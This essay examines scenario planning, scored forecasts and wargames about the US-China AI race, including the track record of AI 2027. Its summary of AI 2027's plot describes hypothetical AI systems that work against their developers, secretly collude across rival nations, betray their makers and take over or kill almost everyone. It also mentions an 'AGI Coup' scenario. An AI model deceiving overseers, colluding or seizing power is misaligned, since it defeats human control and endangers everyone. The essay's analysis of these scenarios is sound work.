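The exercise uses who gains as one of its axes and works backwards from each outcome to the assumptions it requires, so it cannot show who would gain. Pavel and colleagues took this approach from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and choose "signposts" that would show an assumption failing. The New '90s scenario, for example, depends on other countries remaining short of chips and unable to steal American models. A Chinese laboratory matching the best American models with far fewer chips would be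 a signpost that this scenario was becoming less plausible.

### One policy in eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman avoid this circularity by using possible causes as their axes. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off at systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or waiting to imitate American systems and sell cheap versions?

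The answers produce eight worlds, in which a policy such as American export controls on advanced AI chips can have very different effects. Sullivan and Feldman discuss these controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. The entries marked "inferred" extend their reasoning to the other four.

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Effect of chip controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
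| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Help greatly; the United States should make them as strict as it can enforce | Stated |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Help as insurance in case China starts racing, but could harm by provoking it to start | Inferred |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Wasted if China has good chips of its own; otherwise buy some time | Stated |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Might lengthen a brief American lead; wasted if copying takes few chips | Inferred |
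| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Help to slow China, but harm if they hold back American sales abroad | Stated |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Mostly wasted, since the American lead is already comfortable | Inferred |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Help little, and in extreme cases harm the effort to spread American systems | Stated |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Harm, by costing American firms sales in a contest over whose systems the world uses | Inferred |

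Chip controls are most valuable when AI models are hard to copy and superintelligence is possible. When copying is easy, a government also needs to know why it is easy. If Chinese firms are training their models on the answers of American ones, a chip shortage still limits how many copies they can run. That limit disappears if the firms have good chips of their own.

Sullivan and Feldman suggest that policymakers test each policy against a base case, the world they think most likely. They also suggest asking which policies would work in other worlds too, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong, with special attention to the most dangerous worlds, particularly World One. Chip controls, for example, could have lasting effects even though a president can lift them. If China built its own chip industry in response, that industry would remain after the controls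 had gone.

The controls can therefore change which world the United States is in. Strict controls make copying harder, but they could also lead China to race, or eventually make copying easier by giving China a reason to develop better chips. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American policy can affect the answers to their questions, at least at the margins.

RAND's scenarios include a risk that is missing from Sullivan and Feldman's table. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, losing access to advanced chips adds to China's fear of economic strangulation, much as American sanctions added to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, and China may threaten to seize Taiwan. None of the eight worlds includes a war that chip controls helped to cause. A planner who used only the table would probably underestimate the danger of strict controls in World One.

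### Planning by phases

CNAS divides the future into stages instead of along axes. At first both superpowers are pursuing AGI, then one is about to get it, then only one has it, and finally both do. At each stage, AGI could affect the balance of power through five mechanisms: economic growth and production, influence over information, military capability, loss of control of the AI, and effects on politics.

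These mechanisms may work against one another. The only country with AGI might gain new weapons and factories while mass unemployment destabilised its politics. Under the framework, a country could therefore develop AGI first and still end up weaker, a possibility the first-mover claim excludes.

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. This would help in the third phase, but only if AGI could be copied before the phase ended. CNAS also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, which would be useful in every phase and would help the government tell which phase it was in. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival, and a plan that depends on recognising the third phase might then start too late.

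### What the axes leave out

Supporters of scenarios often say that scenarios widen the imagination. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. But the choice of axes can narrow what people consider. Heikki Patomäki, a scholar of international relations, reports a critic's suspicion that scenario-building can become a form of power, with experts limiting the futures that others imagine. Patomäki was writing about world politics in general, but the AI scenarios give the suspicion some support.

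Sullivan and Feldman's worlds differ in whether China races, but the United States is ahead in all of them. They mention China reaching superintelligence first only as a contingency within World One. Their axes also leave out whether anyone can control a superintelligence. They would add an axis for this if superintelligence came clearly within reach, but by then the government might have little time to prepare. Their questions directly cover two of the first-mover claim's five premises, self-improvement and diffusion, but don't include whether AI capability turns into power.

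Smaller sets of scenarios leave out more possible futures. The AI company Anthropic has published just two scenarios for 2028, and *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an intelligence explosion, has two endings.

One remedy is to use far more scenarios. The RAND report on deep uncertainty recommends having a computer generate hundreds to millions of them, so that at least one is likely to be close to what happens. Analysts then look for strategies with low regret across all the scenarios, and for ways to adapt those strategies as events unfold. A government could use Sytsma's 4,000 simulations of leaders and followers this way, testing its policies in every run without treating the share of runs in which they succeed as a probability.

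A computer can vary only the factors a modeller has included. Sytsma assumed that AI stays under control, so none of his 4,000 runs contains an AGI Coup, while RAND's set of eight scenarios includes one. Large collections are better at finding unexpected combinations of known factors. Conversations with people who disagree are probably better at finding factors the modeller left out, but they depend on who takes part. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technical questions.

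### Can scenarios guide spending without probabilities?

In the budget example, splitting the money had the smallest maximum regret. Now let p be the probability that a lead in AI lasts, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores are

- 2 + 8p for spending everything on advanced models
- 8 − 6p for spending everything on putting AI to use
- 6 + p for splitting the money

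Splitting is best only if p is between about 29 and 57 per cent. A government that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a lasting lead should spend everything on putting AI to use, which has an expected score of 7.4 against 6.1. Someone who chooses the split without stating a probability is still acting as if p were in that middle range.

The regret rule is also sensitive to extreme scenarios, so anyone who can add a frightening enough one can determine the budget. Suppose someone adds a fourth future in which the country's survival depends on having the most advanced AI. Spending everything on advanced models scores 0 in that future, the split scores −50, and spending nothing on them scores −100. The largest regrets become 7, 50 and 100, so the rule now favours putting all the money into advanced models, however unlikely the new future is.

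Counting the futures in which a plan works doesn't show how likely it is to work, because some futures may be more likely than others. If each of the five premises of the first-mover claim can be true or false, there are 32 possible worlds, and all five premises hold in only one. The probability of that world is about 3 per cent if all 32 are equally likely, but about 33 per cent if each premise has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it. Chip controls clearly help in some of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, but counting those worlds is of little use without an estimate of how likely each one is.

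Sullivan and Feldman accept this. They want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and China's investment, and to update the odds of each world. In their version of the view, scenarios help people decide what to estimate, and rough probabilities then help them decide what to buy.

Scenarios can guide spending even without estimates of how likely they are, when a measure is cheap and useful in almost every future. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts discussed what the US government could do about AI misuse, proliferation and loss of control. They broadly agreed that AI could pose serious risks even though its timeline is uncertain and people dispute what "AGI" means. Better security for AI models and a reliable way to talk to China in a crisis would be useful in most of the futures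 described here, so a government can fund both without settling those questions first.

Governments cannot afford to prepare fully for every scenario when the measures are expensive. *AI National Security Scenarios*, an account of a Canadian workshop held in 2025, urges them to prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. But a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Sullivan and Feldman say the United States might have to consider in World One, would be largely wasted in World Eight. To decide whether to start one, a government needs at least a rough idea of which world is more likely.

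### Evidence that scenario planning improves decisions

The best-known evidence for scenario planning is Shell's experience in 1973, but it is weak. It concerns one company and comes largely from people who did the planning. Nobody can observe how Shell would have reacted without the scenarios. Other companies may have used scenarios, gained nothing and never written about it.

Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can compare people who use scenarios with people who don't. One of the more direct tests is *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, who gave management students a strategic decision and varied the planning method. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Students who completed the full scenario process also did better on the study's measure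 of decision quality.

This is some evidence that scenarios improve how people reason, but much weaker evidence that they would help a government with AGI. The students were doing an exercise. They had no rival trying to outwit them, and they didn't have to wait years to learn whether they had chosen well. A more relevant test would give some officials scenarios and others an ordinary briefing, then put both groups through the same unexpected crisis.

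## The view that scenarios should be forecasts that can be scored

The main reason for wanting scenarios to be forecasts is that a government that needs rough odds for different futures will want to know how good the forecaster's past odds have been. An author who commits to dates and quantities can turn out to be wrong. Readers then learn how far to trust the author's next forecast, and the author can find out which assumption failed. CFG's Plateau scenario can't be checked this way because it was never a forecast.

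### How scoring works

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty for each question is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average penalty. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

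Here is an invented example with two analysts and three events.

| Event within a year | Did it happen? | Analyst A | A's penalty | Analyst B | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States tightens chip controls | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A Chinese model becomes the world's best | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The two countries sign an AI treaty | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
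| **Brier score** | | | **0.27** | | **0.09** |

Analyst A was almost exactly right twice, but one confident mistake made the overall score worse than if the analyst had answered 50 per cent every time. Analysts can also expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. An analyst who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 per cent and 0.30 for saying the event is certain.

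Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck. Most written scenarios also describe a single course of events without giving a probability for each step, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Graders instead use looser measures, such as how many claims came true or how fast events moved compared with the story.

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

The main example of a scenario written as a forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025 with predictive accuracy as their stated goal. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made a similar attempt in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the earlier scenario correctly predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping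 American controls on chip exports, among other things.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's claims for its first three years. Seven of nine claims were totally correct for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Of all 35, 19 were correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts mean little. The share that was totally correct fell from 78 to 44 per cent, as one would expect when a forecast reaches further ahead.

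### How the authors built *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the first period of *AI 2027*, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Many of the numbers came from separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI systems' goals and the speed of progress.

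AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends to forecast 2025 and 2026. One came from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability.

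From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which makes past trends a poor guide. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that events in that year could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander therefore suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

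### What happens to the United States and China

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research into one project, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, by copying pieces of it from 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

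The theft does not let China catch up. By August, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25-fold, but DeepCent's only tenfold. American companies have 70 per cent of the world's computing power, and China has 10 per cent. China's proposals for an arms control treaty fail. The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan. The story reflects one side of the dispute over diffusion, in which a stolen model is worth much less to a country with few chips to run it on.

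In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes six to four on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. The two countries' AI systems later make a secret bargain, and the successor they design together kills almost everyone in 2030.

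In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead. The government makes the other leading American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which helps it pull ahead again with a safer design. China's AI, which its makers wrongly believe they control, secretly agrees to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Communist Party, and countries join a world government under American control.

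The first-mover claim comes true only in the slowdown ending, and in an unusual way. The United States never has to disarm China, because China's own AI changes sides. Even then, much of the power belongs to the small committee that controls the American AI. In the race ending, the United States stays ahead until humans lose control, so it does not benefit from being first.

Some of these claims are about technology and some are about power, and they differ in how easily anyone can check them.

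| Claim in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Subject | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | Mid-2025 | Technology | Published test scores |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | Resources | Estimates of chip production, imports and smuggling |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | Power | Mostly public actions |
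| China steals the best American model | February 2027 | Power | Only if someone reveals the theft |
| The United States refuses a Chinese offer of a pause | November 2027 | Power | Diplomatic records, perhaps decades later |
| The United States leads a world government, or AI kills almost everyone | 2030 | Power | Too late to be useful |

### The record so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that the quantities in the scenario were changing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. They judged most qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on schedule.

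The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score was forecast to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 per cent. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, also changes the result, giving a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse measure.

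Authors who grade their own predictions have an interest in the result, but these two published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, so others can check their work. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review six months after publication, found that an AI agent passed the OSWorld score the authors had projected for August 2025, but not until October.

A more serious problem is that some metrics matter more than others. The story's later events depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026 that speedup was behind schedule, and high revenue does little to make up for the lag. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story. By their new figures, AI was helping researchers at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start.

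### Criticisms of the model

The forecast of when AI would automate coding depended heavily on METR's measurements of task length. The forecasters acknowledge that a graph they shared contained an error. Progress on METR's tasks was only 66 per cent as fast as the curve on that graph predicted, but 104 per cent as fast as a central run of the model itself predicted. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have wrongly concluded that the model overestimated the pace of progress.

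Another criticism concerns how much depends on a few guesses. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* recalls an objection to an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a complicated model may really hinge on one or two numbers. The same is true here. The shape of the trend is one such guess. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles in four months. If every doubling takes four months, the length grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the length becomes infinite in the same 40 months, because

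4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40

A few years of noisy data cannot easily tell these curves apart.

The other guess is how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate from a three-year task to a one-year task because a new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", including the possibility that no finite task length might be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

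### How the dates moved

The first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it to write software. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, AI automates coding in March 2027 and exceeds the best human AI researchers by August or September |
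| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

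In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the change mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The main new evidence in the November update was a METR report, from which it inferred that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

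Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier penalty of at least 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. One such miss does not discredit a model, since events with a 4 per cent chance should happen one time in 25, but this miss was on the quantity that mattered most.

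Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because several of the methods use the same METR report or Anthropic's own figures. Agreement among forecasters has a similar weakness. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates in response to the METR report, though he also finds many sceptics.

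Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence surprises them, and these authors recorded each change and gave reasons for it. Critics could still say that dates which move by a year or more in a few months are of little use to a government. A planner would do better to prepare for the whole range of dates forecast since 2025 than to rely on the latest median.

### Splitting a scenario into questions

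Someone who thinks *AI 2027* is unlikely as a whole may still agree with parts of it. Conditional forecasts let people assess those parts separately. For example, if China steals a leading American model in 2027, how likely is a Chinese company to have the world's best model a year later? People can compare answers even if they disagree about whether the theft will happen. But the answers can be scored only if it does, so forecasts with unlikely conditions are rarely scored.

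In a question tree, forecasters start with a question about the distant future, then look for questions that will be settled sooner and whose answers would change their forecast most. Suppose an analyst gives a 12 per cent chance that one country will dominate the others by 2040. She also gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese companies will stay within three months of the best American model throughout 2027. If they do, she would lower her forecast to 4 per cent, and if they don't, she would raise it to 24 per cent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12. The question about Chinese companies is worth asking because either answer would change her forecast considerably, whereas a question about whether the American and Chinese presidents will meet might move it only to 11 or 13 per cent.

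Scoring the near-term question in 2028 won't test the inference from its answer to the outcome in 2040. Two analysts could both predict the gap between the companies correctly and still disagree about whether a large gap means a 24 or a 2 per cent chance of dominance.

### Asking experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of an international network of policy institutes about what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, of which 237 covered every section.

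The respondents disagreed about who would be able to build the most advanced AI. While 46 per cent expected this ability to stay concentrated, which CFR defined as two or three actors having it, 54 per cent expected it to spread towards dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent chose a position near the middle. Respondents agreed much more about governance, and over 80 per cent expected global AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent. Nearly 70 per cent thought AI companies would gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors.

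The sample affects the first result. Among respondents who gave their age, 41 per cent were 65 or older. Only 32 per cent of these older respondents expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. Of those who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America. A younger group, or one with more people in Asia, might have answered differently.

The survey's respondents also made rough conditional forecasts by saying how various events would change their answers. More than half thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI capabilities further, and over 65 per cent thought the release of a major open model would spread them.

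However, respondents answered the main questions on a slider from 0 to 100, and its position is not a probability. Someone who chose 70 might have been 70 per cent sure that AI would spread widely, or quite certain that it would spread moderately, so the answer can't be given a Brier score in 2035. A scorable version would ask for the probability that companies in at least ten countries will have models above a stated level on a stated date. Even that would not test the first-mover claim directly, since two or three leading actors could balance one another.

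### Testing beliefs about the past

Counterfactuals can't be scored, because nobody learns what would have happened. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) propose testing them indirectly, by asking how much a different past would change a person's forecasts.

They interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations, read the work of many more, and sorted the views into four schools of thought by how aggressive and how capable each considered China. They estimated the probability each school would give to each of five possible futures, for a total of 20 forecasts. They then imagined four changes to history, such as the United States staying in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and revised all 20 forecasts for each change.

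Most forecasts barely changed. The school most worried about China gave a 39 per cent chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years. Its estimate fell only to 32 per cent on the assumption that the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, a policy this school strongly favoured.

A large change of mind about China can produce a modest change in the forecast. Suppose the school is 80 per cent sure that China is aggressive, and gives a 45 per cent chance of an attack if it is and 15 per cent if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 39 per cent. To bring it down to 32 per cent, the school's confidence that China is aggressive has to fall from 80 to about 57 per cent.

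The 80 per cent is Scoblic and colleagues' estimate, and the 45 and 15 are invented. In their study, which they call a pilot, the researchers inferred the probabilities from what the experts had said and written. The method can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but not whether they are true. It would work well for claims about the AI race. Someone who says that chip controls decided who leads in AI could state how much their forecast for 2030 would change if the United States had never imposed them. A change of two percentage points would show that they consider the controls less important than they claimed.

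### The first-mover claim as a chain

The first-mover claim can also be split into questions. The table gives two invented probabilities for each of the claim's five premises. The first is for the premise on its own, and the second assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | On its own | If those above hold |
|---|---|---|
| One country gains a lasting lead | 50% | 50% |
| AI speeds up its own improvement | 50% | 70% |
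| Diffusion is slow | 30% | 60% |
| AI capability turns into power | 35% | 50% |
| Rivals do not stop the leader in time | 80% | 60% |
| **Product** | **2%** | **6%** |

Only the second column gives the right product, because multiplying the first treats the premises as independent, which they aren't. If one country has kept a long lead while its AI improves itself, diffusion is probably slow, because fast copying would have ended the lead. Links between premises can also lower a probability. Rivals usually have little reason to attack, but they have much more if the leader is pulling away. In this example, ignoring the links makes the claim look a third as likely as it should.

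A second error is to treat 6 per cent as the chance that the first country to build AGI will dominate. It is only the chance that all five premises hold. Dominance could come about in other ways, for example through Sytsma's deployment feedback without an intelligence explosion, or through a betrayal by the rival's AI, as in *AI 2027*. If there is a 5 per cent chance of dominance when at least one premise fails, the total is

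0.063 + 0.937 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. The other routes look minor, but they nearly double the total. This calculation assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI. An 80 per cent chance of keeping control would bring the total down to about 9 per cent.

Both errors make the claim look too unlikely. A person who reads a vivid story instead of multiplying probabilities may overestimate its likelihood because of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

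### Do good scores on technology earn trust on power?

The grades for *AI 2027* so far mostly cover test scores, money and computing power. Its main claims about global power concern later dates or are hard to check, so progress at 75 per cent of the predicted pace is very weak evidence about whether China would steal a model or an American president would refuse a treaty.

Reviews of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, have a similar gap. *How did Leopold do?* added a section on his claims about the United States and China after a reader pointed out that it had covered them too little. The reader argued that China's government was holding back its own AI companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips, which would be surprising if it were racing towards AGI. If true, this also counts against *AI 2027*, in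 which China commits itself fully to the race in mid-2026.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with the others open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. This error matters for forecasts of power because good open models help followers keep up, so a forecaster who is right about how fast AI improves can still be wrong about who gets it.

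Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a mixed record on politics. He foresaw the chip controls, a government decision, but AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Still, Scoblic and colleagues point to tournaments, funded by an American intelligence research agency, in which the best forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities for geopolitical events, though they also note that expertise in a subject gives surprisingly little advantage.

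If a scenario's technology forecasts score well, that should still raise confidence in its political claims somewhat, because those claims depend on the technology arriving. Suppose a reader gives the technology a 30 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, gives the political outcome a 20 per cent chance. The outcome then has a 6 per cent chance. If a run of accurate forecasts raises the 30 per cent to 60, the outcome's chance doubles to 12 per cent. The 20 per cent should not change, because the technology forecasts did not test it.

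Forecasters would need a track record on political questions that will be settled soon to earn trust on that number. They could give probabilities that China will merge its leading AI companies' research by the end of 2027, that the US government will take control of an American AI company, or that either government will publicly accuse the other of stealing a leading model.

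## The view that games show how decision-makers would behave

Whether a government would seize an AI company or attack a rival's data centres depends on how a few people react to a situation none of them has faced before. Someone writing a scenario has to guess how they would react. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four only because the writers chose that result.

Thomas Schelling, who designed crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, argued that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however careful or imaginative they are. Someone writing a scenario alone may therefore miss a move that an opponent might make. In a scenario about a race to AGI, an author might have China either speed up its research or attack, whereas a person playing China might bribe an engineer at the leading American laboratory.

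A surprising move in a game shows only that a player thought of it. To learn what leaders would probably do, researchers need players who think like those leaders and enough games to distinguish a pattern from chance.

### How a game works

Organisers divide the players into teams, such as governments and companies, and tell each team its goals, its resources and what it knows. These briefings can differ, so a team may be wrong about how far ahead its rival is. In each turn the teams negotiate and then choose their moves, often without seeing each other's. An adjudicator decides what happens, using rules, dice or personal judgement, and tells each team what it would realistically find out.

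*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sizes of game. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players say how they would respond to a single prompt, and the consequences are usually not worked out. In a tabletop exercise, moves have consequences, but one adjudicator can usually manage them. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

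The adjudicator's beliefs affect the results. Suppose a Chinese team tries to steal an American model in each of ten games. An adjudicator who thinks such thefts succeed 70 per cent of the time will see about seven successes, and one who thinks they succeed 20 per cent of the time will see about two. Neither will learn anything about how secure American companies are. They could learn something about how the American team responds once it discovers the theft, because the players decide that.

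### One-off games and experiments

In a seminar game, one group works through a scenario and the organisers write down what happened. This is useful for collecting ideas, but it makes it hard to tell why the players made a particular decision. If the American team bombs a data centre, the reason could be the scenario, one forceful player or the approaching end of the session.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), argue that games can help political scientists study events too rare to observe, in a setting closer to real decision-making than a survey. They also discuss difficulties, including who agrees to play and whether the results apply to people outside the game. Researchers can look for causes by having many groups play the same game with a single feature varied between groups.

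For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider and two colleagues ran war games with 580 players. They varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own hacking tool was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces. A country with AGI might acquire such tools. If the result carries over, that country's belief that it can disarm its rival may be more dangerous than the rival's fear of being disarmed.

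Experiments like this need many people. Suppose that 30 per cent of groups attack in one version of a game and 50 per cent attack in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 93 groups for each version. With five players to a group, that is 930 people, far more senior officials than most organisers can recruit. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) complain that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed neither measure statistical significance properly nor include enough control games.

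### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first developed Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to advanced AI, in the late 2010s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe patterns that recurred across 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, typically representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

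In each turn, a team takes up to two actions it invents and divides its research effort among technologies on a chart. It can keep either choice secret. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and the facilitator uses these to decide the outcomes of the actions. The technology at the top of the chart is AI that would change daily life as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

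These games did not strongly support the first-mover claim. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, a pattern the facilitators call "winners take all". One side also led in AI research while the other led in hacking surprisingly often, so the research leader could lose its secrets at the last moment. A few games ended before anyone reached the most advanced AI because one side had gained a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power.

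In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the side that was ahead, as the theory of preventive war would predict. Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the result. Military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave everyone a reason to rush.

Some of these patterns owe a good deal to the rules.

| What recurred | How the design encouraged it |
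|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late to new AI | The designers had companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early |
| Hacking was often decisive near the end | Cyber power is one of three kinds of power in the game, and building it up is a way to win |
| Several teams reached the most advanced AI together | The facilitator could announce an independent breakthrough that every team could use |
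| Parties to an AI treaty cheated | The facilitator could ask each party in private whether it wanted to cheat |

Teams often broke hastily drafted agreements in the closing minutes of a game, when no later turns remained for anyone to punish them. Real governments do not know which turn is the last, so they have more reason to protect their reputations.

The organisers presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the players on the two teams tended to sit at the same table and plan everything together without being asked to. This is evidence of how the players think China works, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese officials and executives would behave. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China.

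The record of the games is also weak. It comes from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and then wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe frequency with words such as "common" and "most" instead of counts. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees already worry about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their findings are best read as a list of things that could happen in an AI race.

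### RAND's exercises

In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as advisers to the president of the United States. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. They took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 to 14 players per run. He says the exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

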